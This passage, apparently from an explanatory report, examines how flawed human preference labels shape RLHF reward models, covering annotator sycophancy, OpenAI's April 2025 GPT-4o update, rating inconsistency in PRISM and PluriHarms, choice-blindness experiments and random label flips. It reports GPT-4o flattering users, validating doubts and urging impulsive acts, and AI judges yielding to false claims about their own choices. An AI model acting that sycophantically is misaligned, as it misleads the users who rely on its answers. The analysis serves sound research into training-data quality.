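Annotators could favour agreement out of politeness, even if they think the user is wrong, or because they share the user's belief, which is most likely when the annotator is the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that reward models are more sycophantic when people label answers to their own prompts than when they label answers to someone else's.

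The crowdworkers in Sharma's experiment judged corrections of other people's misconceptions. If the conjecture is right, those results understate the bias in data from users who rate their own conversations.

The three datasets in the table differ in who judged the answers, but they don't settle whether this affects the preference for agreement. Chatbot Arena's voters, who are real users comparing answers to their own questions, showed by far the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. Over all claims, however, the preference was slightly stronger in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers played the part of a user. The datasets also differ in their questions and instructions. A proper test would give the same pairs of answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to strangers, and count how often each group chose agreement with a false claim.

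### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a product involved users' ratings, which differ from the comparisons that developers pay annotators to make. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

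In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer and more cautious account on 2 May explained that the update had, among other changes, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI wrote that such feedback can sometimes favour agreeable replies and had "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

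OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the ratings were one of several changes, including others to memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the problem in combination. In this assessment, the changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Memory sometimes made the effects worse, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. It also did not blame paid annotators or explain what the primary reward signal consisted of.

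The reward gap can help explain how a useful extra signal could have this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agreeing with a false claim scores 0.3 points below correcting it on the primary signal, but 0.5 points above in users' ratings. If the ratings have 20% of the total weight, the combined gap is 0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 0.5, or −0.14. If they have 50%, it is +0.1. Changing only the weights in this way means that training at η = 5 takes a policy that starts at 30% agreement to 18% in the first case and 41% in the second.

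People who click a thumbs-up are judging a reply to their own message, so the episode fits the conjecture about people who label replies to their own prompts, but too much else changed in the same update to confirm it. Unlike someone making a pairwise comparison, a user who clicks a thumbs-up sees only one reply and may never learn what a good correction would have looked like.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the required tests measured sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the users' approval. That approval was weak evidence against sycophancy, because if users' ratings had helped make the model too agreeable, more ratings from users were likely to favour the result. Ziegler and colleagues had called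 this circularity perilous in 2019.

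## The same annotator rating the same item differently

A developer without an answer key can still check an annotator's consistency by asking the same question twice. If the answers conflict and nothing relevant has changed in between, either one of them misstates what the annotator prefers or the annotator has no settled preference. This check requires no expert or outside facts, but it doesn't show which answer to trust.

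Social scientists compared people's repeated answers to the same questions long before anyone trained AI on human choices. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Converse (1964) used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On many issues, people's earlier answers hardly predicted their later ones. Converse concluded that many of them had no opinion and had answered more or less at random. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes.

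Psychologists found that the way a question is asked can change the answer. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described preference reversals, in which people chose one gamble over another but then put a higher price on the one they had turned down. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that equivalent descriptions of a choice can lead to different decisions, which is called framing. For instance, a treatment with a 90% survival rate appeals to people more than one with a 10% mortality rate. By 1995, Slovic was writing that preferences are constructed, meaning that people often form a preference when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind, rather than recalling one they already hold. An annotator judging the painkiller answers might think of brevity after reading a rambling text, and of safety after reading about an overdose.

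### Repeated answers in PRISM

In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for these effects in two datasets built for AI research. (The first section mentioned this position paper by its running title, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.) One dataset was PRISM (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*), built from 1,500 people's conversations with 21 models. People rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they could not see.

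Ghafouri and colleagues searched the PRISM dataset for cases where one person rated very similar material more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs (19.9%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. But in 70 of the 136, the person rated two different answers to the same prompt, which people are supposed to score differently if one is better. Only 65 pairs had identical answers, and in 44 of those the same model wrote both.

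The same paper also reports a robustness check with the same similarity threshold. It counted 43,933 pairs, and in 55% of them the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. The paper doesn't reconcile the two counts. The larger count may consist mostly of different answers to the same prompt, since PRISM shows people up to four answers at a time.

The researchers sorted the 44 exact repeats into four types.

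| Type | Cases | Reason for the label | Example, with one person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | the exchange offers nothing to have a preference about | a polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | reasonable criteria point in different directions | a neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | a score makes no sense for the answer | a reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
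| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | the person probably has real views that are still forming | agreement with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases because the scores conflicted, so the percentages describe only inconsistent ratings. They acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

The labels are also interpretations. The researchers assigned them by reading each exchange and asking what preference anyone could plausibly have about it. They then cite the strong link between content and label as evidence for the scheme, since all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, were labeled non-attitudes. But labeling by content would produce that link even if the scheme were wrong. Under their framework, instability over time indicates a non-attitude, and sensitivity to wording indicates a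 constructed preference. The text was identical each time in all 44 cases, so by that test alone they would all be non-attitudes.

Some of the conflicts may have more ordinary explanations. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50, and if the slider starts in the middle, those annotators may not have moved it. After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM shows two answers from the same model side by side, and short replies such as "You're welcome!" could easily be identical. Some of the conflicting pairs may therefore be identical replies on a single screen, which a person might score differently because the task seemed to call for a choice. Still, scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same greeting don't reflect any sensible preference.

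### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

For the other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). The prompts were users' requests, not model outputs. Since no prompt appeared twice, Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find prompts with similar meanings. They found seven pairs of prompts, which gave 673 pairs of ratings by the same person. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of these (36%).

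The researchers considered many of those differences correct. They judged only three of the seven pairs to be equivalent. In each of the other four, they decided which prompt a thoughtful person should rate as more harmful. For instance, asking what personal details a school keeps on its pupils is more invasive than asking how it records grades. In about 106 of the 240 cases (44%), people rated the expected prompt more than 15 points higher.

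In 31 cases, people rated the prompt that should have been less harmful more than 15 points higher than the other prompt. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. These cases are more likely to be errors, although some may come from people who misread the scale.

On the three equivalent pairs, 16.7% of the 281 pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, one person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

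Different ratings for paired prompts are evidence of inconsistency only to the extent that the prompts were equivalent. In one of the three pairs, both prompts asked how to find weaknesses in an app, but one specified "without exploiting them" and the other asked for detailed steps. The researchers say elsewhere in the analysis that a stated safety purpose should make a prompt less harmful. An annotator who rated the two app prompts differently may have been applying the same principle.

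The analysis also has no baseline, because nobody in PluriHarms rated an unchanged prompt twice. Suppose each rating contains random error with a standard deviation of 15 points. The difference between two ratings would then have a standard deviation of about 21 points, and about 16% of pairs would differ by more than 30 points even if wording had no effect.

Averages are more informative here because random error largely cancels out. The two reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording probably pushed people in the same direction. The app prompts averaged 48.2 and 49.3, although 22.2% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. Only the reactor result looks like the kind of framing Tversky and Kahneman described. It is also more worrying for training, because a reward model would learn a shared reaction to certain words, whereas differences like those on the app prompts would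 mostly add random error. In a follow-up survey of only 15 people by Ghafouri and colleagues, rewording significantly shifted the average rating for one of two pairs (p = 0.025).

### Harm ratings from more and less consistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency also affects what a group of annotators decides. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated for each person and theme

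inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings picked at random.

A ratio near 0 means someone gives every prompt in a theme almost the same rating, while a ratio near 1 means the ratings within the theme are no more alike than ratings picked at random.

Annotators below the median ratio gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than those above it. The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators and took the majority verdict on whether each prompt scored above 50. According to the main text, leaving out the less consistent annotators reversed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The appendix instead lists 17 reversed prompts for this simulation, or 11% if all 150 were used, and another 11 when the panels contained only the less consistent annotators. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%,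 so the figure in the main text may combine both simulations.

The paper interprets this as unstable annotators being too permissive. However, Li, Mire and colleagues had deliberately written prompts on the same subject that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful annotator should give very different ratings within a theme. For example, if two themes, self-harm and finance, each have five prompts of rising harmfulness, an annotator who reads every prompt might rate them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 in both themes. Another who looks only at the topic might rate every self-harm prompt 90 and every finance prompt 20. The careful annotator's ratio would be about 1, while the other's would be 0, the best possible score.

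Nobody knows how many real annotators resembled either one. But people who treat every prompt on a sensitive subject as harmful would have low ratios and high average ratings, which could explain part of the 13-point gap. A gap of that size would also reverse many verdicts in this dataset, because its designers aimed for 64% of the prompts to fall near the middle of the harm scale.

Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve one. If the remaining annotators had judged mainly by topic, filtering could make a model worse, for example by teaching it to refuse harmless questions about self-harm.

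### Choosing between the same two outputs twice

Ratings can also change without affecting a pairwise comparison. Suppose an annotator gives the two painkiller answers 80 and 60 on Monday, then 50 and 30 on Thursday. Both ratings fell by 30 points, but the annotator would choose the same answer both times. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues acknowledge that a slider makes each person's ratings noisier because it demands more thought than a choice. The ratings of 10, 50 and 100 for the greeting therefore don't show that the same person would have changed their mind when choosing between two greetings.

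*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people repeat their choices. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT, where only one answer in each pair used information about them. Ten people returned three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons, that difference could be chance. The researchers then trained and tested their reward model on only the strong preferences. It predicted 72.8% of those choices correctly, but because the test also excluded weak preferences, this accuracy doesn't show whether leaving them out of training helped.

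Much larger studies of political opinion have found similar instability. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, repeated a question later in the same survey, after other questions. It was usually a choice between two candidates or policies. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by coin flip.

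The first section's agreement formula, p² + (1 − p)², also works for one person's repeated answers if p is the chance that they give their usual answer. A 77% match implies that p is about 0.87, and a 68% match implies 0.8. (Some of the repeated judgments of ChatGPT answers may have been ties, in which case 0.8 is too low.) By this estimate, a single choice is a fairly good guide to what a person usually prefers, even when a quarter or a third of repeated choices conflict. With enough comparisons, a reward model could learn the right order if people depart from their usual answers at random.

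Jenke and King attribute much of the instability in people's answers to randomness in human decisions, which remains even when the preference and the question stay the same. They reject the two usual explanations, that people have no real preferences and that researchers ask bad questions. Against the first, they point to decades of evidence that citizens hold genuine views on major issues and rarely change them without a reason. Against the second, they improved the wording of four questions from a national election survey and found that answers did not become significantly more stable. If they are right, a changed answer is weak evidence that someone has no real preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues are too quick to discard such answers as containing no signal. However, people may have firmer views on politics than on two replies from a chatbot.

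Asking people both to rate answers separately and to choose between them can reveal preference reversals. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found in *Peering Through Preferences* that ratings and pairwise choices disagreed in 58% of 500 human comparisons. That figure includes cases where only one method produced a tie, so the rate of true reversals was lower. They collected the ratings and choices independently, so some of the disagreement may be between different people. In some cases, annotators gave the more detailed answer a higher rating but chose the more accurate one when they saw the two together.

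Two years after PRISM, 530 of its participants returned for *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They talked to four models at once, then rated and ranked the four conversations. The conversation they rated highest was also the one they ranked first 68.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. Yet 92% agreed that the description of good AI behaviour they had written two years earlier still reflected their preferences, though nearly half of the participants edited theirs. Agreeing with one's own statement is easier than reproducing it from memory, but their stated preferences still seem to have been steadier than their judgments of particular conversations.

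Annotators can be consistent when the task is more clearly defined. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. No rating changed by more than one point. Judging similarity is more descriptive than judging which answer is better, which may explain why these ratings were more consistent than preference judgments.

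### Consistency checks in practice

The main practical objection to repeating items is cost. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that even a small share of repeats provides useful information. In their example, five annotators judge 2,000 items each at $0.50 per judgment. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 judgments, which raises the budget from $5,000 to $5,250. They recommend leaving at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and including at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. People seldom seem to notice the repeats. Jenke and King cite an earlier study in which none of 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a repeated question.

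Twenty repeats are enough to catch someone who answers at random, but not to rank ordinary annotators. A person who repeats 75% of their choices in the long run would usually repeat 11 to 18 out of 20. Repeats alone can't distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences. To tell them apart, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest rewording 10 to 15% of the items without changing their meaning and giving the two versions to different annotators. If the average judgments differ, the wording has probably influenced them. The reactor and app prompts show how hard it is to write two versions that differ only in wording.

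A second objection is that the inconsistencies are just lapses of attention. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks, and that the remaining annotators could tell clearly harmless prompts from clearly harmful ones. They add that lapses should not depend on content, whereas in PRISM the type of inconsistency did. This last argument is weak because the researchers used the content to decide the type. Attention checks also don't rule out occasional lapses, especially among people who rate 150 prompts. Technical prompts about reactors may be the ones people are most tempted to skim. Nearly all of Hosking's crowdworkers noticed when an answer addressed the wrong question, but they missed most of the factual errors.

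Ghafouri and colleagues point out that ordinary noise models assume random errors that cancel out, while reactions to wording or task design are systematic. They are sympathetic to the possible objection that reward modelling already allows for noise and needs only a richer model of it, and they see behavioural science as a guide to which patterns that model should include. The disagreement is fairly small, since a developer would need repeated and reworded items to fit such a model.

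Consistency checks can't detect a bias that stays the same. Jenke and King give the example of adding the word "baby" to a question about abortion. This could change many people's answers without making them less stable, because the word would be there both times the question was asked. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "brief" would also pass every consistency check, and one who is drawn to confident wording might too. If errors on separate days were independent, someone with a 20% chance of choosing the right painkiller dose would repeat their answer as often as someone with an 80% chance.

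## Annotators shown the answer they had rejected

Developers can look for a constant bias by asking annotators to explain their choices. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "brief" may write that the other answer was too long, and the developers can correct the instructions. This works only if the reason an annotator gives is the one that led to the choice. Psychologists test this by handing people the option they rejected, as though they had chosen it, and asking why they chose it. The experimenters then compare the explanation with the person's actual choice, which they recorded a moment earlier.

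### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After three of the choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had not chosen, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed at the time in 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%. Including every swap that people claimed afterwards to have recognised raised the figure to no more than 26%. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

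Some of the explanations could not have been true. A person who had picked a blonde woman and was then shown a dark-haired one might say they had picked her for her dark hair. Other people described the face they had really chosen, praising a smile while looking at a solemn face. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations no different from the rest in emotion, specificity or certainty. Of the people who noticed no swap, 84% believed they would have noticed one.

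The effect also occurs with taste and smell. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, had people choose between jams by taste and between teas by smell, then switched the samples. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

People who say nothing about a swap may still have noticed it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran a computer version of the experiment with 64 people and eight swaps each. With colour photographs, people mentioned 56.4% of the swaps as they happened. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked people to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30. People identified 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned, and wrongly picked few other pairs. With black-and-white faces like those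 in the 2005 experiment, they identified only 29%. Over both experiments, the researchers estimate that people had silently noticed 65.5% of the swaps they did not mention. Some people may have guessed, or worked out only later that a picture was wrong, which makes the estimate less certain, especially for the faces.

Pupils widen with surprise, and on average they widened more after a swap than after an ordinary trial, even when people didn't mention the swap. Many people said they had kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the mismatch was part of the experiment. But noticing did not make their explanations more truthful. In the photograph experiment, eight of the ten people who never mentioned a swap said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen.

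### Swapped answers to the same prompt

Wu (2026) applied the method to the kind of comparison used to train reward models. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from the test portion of HH-RLHF, the public dataset that Sharma and colleagues had analysed for sycophancy. After ten of the choices, participants saw a new page with one answer, a statement that they had selected it as the better one, and a request to justify the choice. Four of those ten pages showed the answer they had rejected. The pages showed neither the answer's label (A or B) nor the other answer.

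Participants did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%). Wu's margin of error, 86.2% to 94.2%, treats the swaps as independent, although each person supplied four of them.

Two language models read every justification and counted an objection only when the person explicitly stated that the displayed answer was not the one they had selected. Criticising the displayed answer was not enough. The two models agreed on every case, which suggests that the rule is easy to apply, but it may still miss people who noticed the change and didn't mention it. Wu also had language models sort the justifications by which answer they described, then checked the results by hand.

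| What the justification described | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The answer the person had chosen | 69 (34.5%) | praise for details about Columbus that only the chosen answer contained |
| The rejected answer on the page | 42 (21%) | praise for a list of steps that only the rejected answer contained |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

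The 69 justifications in the second row make "blindness" a doubtful label for the result. These people remembered and described their original choice, although a different answer was in front of them. They may not have read the page, or may have noticed the mismatch and carried on. Grassi and colleagues counted a clear reference to the original choice as a report of the swap. By that rule, Wu's participants would have reported 87 of 200 swaps, or 43.5%, not far below the rate for Grassi's colour photographs.

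Indifference probably explains some of the rest. Many pairs in HH-RLHF are very similar, and Wu excluded only those with almost the same wording. In one pair from the dataset's training portion, a user asks for help with a running routine. One answer asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program they are looking for. An annotator who chose one of these and was then shown the other would have little reason to object.

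Wu recorded every choice before making the swap, so the experiment does not show that any label was wrong. The 91% figure is also not an estimate of the share of wrong labels in real datasets, since annotation software does not normally swap answers on purpose. Most annotators never write a justification, and many work on screens that keep both answers in view, where a swap would be easier to spot.

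The experiment does show that a written justification is weak evidence about why someone made a choice. In 42 cases, the stated reason was a feature of the answer the person had rejected. Another 71 justifications would have suited either answer. Suppose an annotator chooses the short, confident answer with the wrong painkiller dose, and the next page presents the correct answer as their choice. If the annotator writes that it "explains the safe limit clearly", a developer might conclude that the annotator judged by accuracy. A justification that names something found only in the chosen answer is better evidence because it shows that the annotator read that answer, but the annotator may still have thought of the reason after choosing.

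### AI judges told that they had chosen the other answer

Wu tested fifteen language models as possible replacements for human annotators. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers, and Wu then replied as if it had preferred the other answer. Depending on the model, between 0% and 34% of these replies went unchallenged. But the models' own reasoning was still in the conversation, so they could find the mismatch by comparing two pieces of text. When Wu removed the reasoning and left only the choice, some models that had accepted almost none of the false claims accepted more than half.

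In another version, Wu reported the model's choice correctly but argued that the other answer was much better. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, nearly always gave in. Current models may behave differently.

An AI judge that produces training labels usually chooses once and gets no reply, so neither weakness would change its labels. The weaknesses matter if a developer checks quality by asking the judge to confirm or explain a choice, because the judge may approve a mistaken record just as a person might.

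### Random label flips

If annotators seldom object to a wrong record of their choice, errors in the records could go unnoticed, for example when a software fault stores the rejected answer as the chosen one. Wu tested how such errors would affect a reward model by swapping the chosen and rejected labels in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF. Wu trained two kinds of reward model on each version of the data: DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma 2, with 2 billion. All were tested on the same 8,552 comparisons with unaltered labels.

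According to curves that Wu fitted to the results, the average reward margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Pairwise accuracy changed much less. With 10% of the labels flipped, DeBERTa's accuracy was 0.9 percentage points lower than with the original labels.

The Bradley-Terry model explains most of this difference. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and a fault flips a random share s of the labels. The share of labels that favour A is then

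0.8(1 − s) + 0.2s = 0.8 − 0.6s.

Training pushes the margin between A and B towards the log-odds of that share. The table compares this calculation with DeBERTa's measured loss of accuracy.

| Labels flipped | Share favouring A | Margin (log-odds) | DeBERTa's loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | – |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 4.5 points |
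| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

At 30% flips, the margin has shrunk by almost two-thirds, but A still scores higher. Pairwise accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so a reward model that reproduced these proportions exactly would lose no accuracy until the flips reached 50%.

Real reward models lose some accuracy earlier because they have limited data and many preferences are close. If 55% of annotators prefer A, flipping 30% of the labels reduces A's share to 52%. In a sample of 100 such labels, B would come out ahead by chance about 31% of the time, compared with 13% before the flips.

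Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged at flip rates that halve the margin. That is fair at 10% but understates the loss at 30%. With half the labels flipped, the data contain no information about which answer people preferred, so accuracy should be close to guessing. DeBERTa's loss of 17.4 points at that level is therefore roughly its whole advantage over guessing, and it had already lost about a quarter of that advantage at 30%.

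Changes that cancel out also don't show up in accuracy. With 10% of the labels flipped, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. For accuracy to fall by only 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would happen without any flips, since two training runs on the same data rarely give identical models.

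Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, had already found similar resistance to random flips. They trained four reward models on each of four datasets, and with 30% of the labels flipped, 13 of the 16 combinations kept at least 90% of their original accuracy. The predicted probabilities moved towards 50% instead of reversing. Calibration error, a common quality measure based on the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, even improved on the UltraFeedback dataset, falling from 0.183 to 0.086.

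Wu suggests that larger reward models may tolerate more flips, because Gemma's margin lasted longer than DeBERTa's. Shen's results give this little support, since on HH-RLHF a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model kept only 78.9% of its accuracy, while a model one-twentieth of its size kept 88.6%. If a reward model matched the label proportions exactly, its margin would halve at 15% flips for a 95% preference, at 22% for an 80% preference, and at no more than 25% for any preference. Gemma's margin halved at 32.6%, which is beyond that limit, so the figure must partly reflect how the model was trained or how Wu fitted the curve.

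The dataset also contained errors before Wu altered it. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, and Wu infers from this that 10 to 15% of the labels were wrong. The first section's formula for agreement gives a higher error rate, about 25% for each group, if both groups were equally reliable and every pair had a right answer.

### When a smaller margin does harm

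Flips shrink large margins by a greater factor than small ones, so no single increase in the optimisation pressure η can restore them all. Training multiplies the scores by η, so if every margin were halved, doubling η would restore the original effect. But at 30% flips, the margin for a 95% preference falls from 2.94 to 0.75, and the margin for a 60% preference falls from 0.41 to 0.16. Restoring the first would take 3.9 times the pressure, and restoring the second 2.5 times. The reward model therefore becomes worse at distinguishing a serious fault, such as a dangerous dose, from a slightly clumsy sentence.

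Wu also used the reward models for best-of-N selection. With the original labels, picking the reward model's top-scored response out of 64 raised a separate "gold" score, a stand-in for true quality, by 0.335. With half the labels flipped, the gain was practically zero, so the reward model chose no better than chance. Yet the scores it gave the responses it picked kept rising as N grew.

That rise is unavoidable because the highest of 64 scores is always at least as high as the highest of the first 32. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 64 is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, even when the scores have nothing to do with quality. A developer who watched only the reward model's scores would see what looked like steady progress. A 50% flip rate is extreme, though. Best-of-N selection uses only the ranking, and most of the ranking survives at lower flip rates.

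Even the worthless scores correlated with answer length. According to Wu's appendix, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped. With 50% flipped it fell to 0.15, but the correlation between the rankings by length and by score was at its highest. Random flips do not favour long answers, so they probably weakened what the model had learned about quality, and a simple feature like length accounted for more of what was left.

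### Flips that depend on the answers

Annotator bias pushes labels in a consistent direction, whereas a software fault might flip them at random. Suppose 80% of annotators would choose the correct painkiller dose if they checked it. If a random fault flips 45% of all labels, the correct answer is still preferred 53% of the time (0.8 − 0.6 × 0.45). But if a confident tone persuades 45% of the people who would have chosen correctly to pick the wrong dose, and nobody switches the other way, the correct answer is preferred only 44% of the time (0.8 × 0.55), and the reward model learns to score the wrong dose higher.

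Experiments with this second kind of error are less reassuring than those with random flips. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), researchers made the chance of a flip depend on features of the example, including length. As the share of flipped labels grew, the accuracy of every standard training method they tried fell sharply on both datasets.

The damage from errors also depends on which pairs contain them. Wu compared flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins to flipping the 30% with the largest, and flipping the close calls did far more damage. This is worrying because annotators are most likely to make mistakes on close calls.

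It is also hard to reconcile with an earlier result on the same dataset. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged their margins for each training pair. For about a quarter of the pairs, the average was negative, meaning that the models on average gave the higher score to the answer the annotator had rejected. Flipping the labels of the 20% of pairs with the lowest averages improved the reward model. A model trained only on pairs with margins near zero did no better than guessing. On this evidence, flipping the labels of the pairs with the smallest margins should help or make little difference.

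The two studies may disagree because they tested reward models against different labels. Wu used the annotators' original choices. Wang and colleagues used a validation set that GPT-4 had cleaned, and GPT-4 had agreed with the annotators on only 16.4% of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest margins. Flipping such labels could bring a reward model closer to GPT-4's judgments and further from the annotators', which would improve its results on Wang's test and worsen them on Wu's. Nobody has tested this explanation.

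### Why statistical tests need something to compare with

Wu's test labels were free of the added errors, but a developer's usually would not be, because a fault that flips 10% of training labels would probably flip 10% of test labels too. A reward model that ranked 67% of pairs correctly would then appear to be right about 64% of the time (0.67 × 0.9 + 0.33 × 0.1). A developer who didn't know the true figure would have no reason to find 64% suspicious.

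More sensitive tests also need a model trained on the original labels for comparison. Wu used McNemar's test, which compares two models using only the test pairs that one ranks correctly and the other does not. With 10% of labels flipped, the test detected a difference between an altered DeBERTa model and an unaltered one in 64% of 25 pairings. With 20% or more flipped, it detected one in every pairing. One altered model was therefore often enough when Wu had an unaltered model to compare it with.

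The other test came from Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*. It checks whether two sets of comparisons follow the same pattern of preferences, without assuming the Bradley-Terry or any other model. The researchers used it to show, for instance, that people's direct comparisons differ from those implied by their ratings. When Wu treated five trained models as judges of every test pair, the test clearly detected even 10% flips.

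The test needs several judges because each set must contain at least two comparisons of the same pair. Rastogi and colleagues proved that with only one comparison per pair, no test can reliably tell the two sets apart unless it makes assumptions about how people choose.

For example, suppose we have two situations. In one, annotators in both sets choose by coin toss. In the other, every pair has a certain winner in each set, but the winners in one set are unrelated to those in the other. With one comparison per pair, the two sets agree on about half the pairs in both situations, so the records look the same. A second comparison of each pair within each set would distinguish the situations, because repeated choices would conflict half the time if annotators tossed coins and never if the winners were certain.

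Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one judgment each, so a dataset of that kind lacks the repeated judgments that Rastogi's test requires. Its developers could pay a second group to judge some of the pairs several times, and have the first group do the same. A significant result would indicate that the two groups choose differently, but the developers would still have to decide which group to believe.

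## Why choices alone cannot separate a bias from a preference

Even if developers had enough accurately recorded choices to predict what any annotator would choose in any comparison, they still wouldn't know whether someone who picks confident answers likes confidence or is misled by it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this claim in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

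### Planners and reward functions

They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer infers what people want from what they do. They describe a person in two parts. The reward function R gives the value the person places on each action in each situation. The planner p turns those values into behaviour, written p(R), and includes all of the person's skill, false beliefs and biases. In the delivery task, for instance, people who judged by regret and people who judged by partial return could want the same payoffs but choose differently because their planners differed.

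An observer sees only a person's behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner that turns it into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

An annotator who always picks the shorter answer may like short answers and choose perfectly, or may like long answers and always choose the one they like least. In general, a perfect maximiser of a reward function R behaves identically to a perfect minimiser of −R, because minimising −R is the same as maximising R. The annotator may also pick short answers out of habit and have no preference at all. Watching the annotator for longer can't rule out any of these explanations, since the choices would be the same under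 all three.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When a problem has too many solutions, the usual response is to prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. By that measure, the absurd explanations do very well, including the one in which an annotator perfectly minimises their own satisfaction, even though it sounds needlessly complicated.

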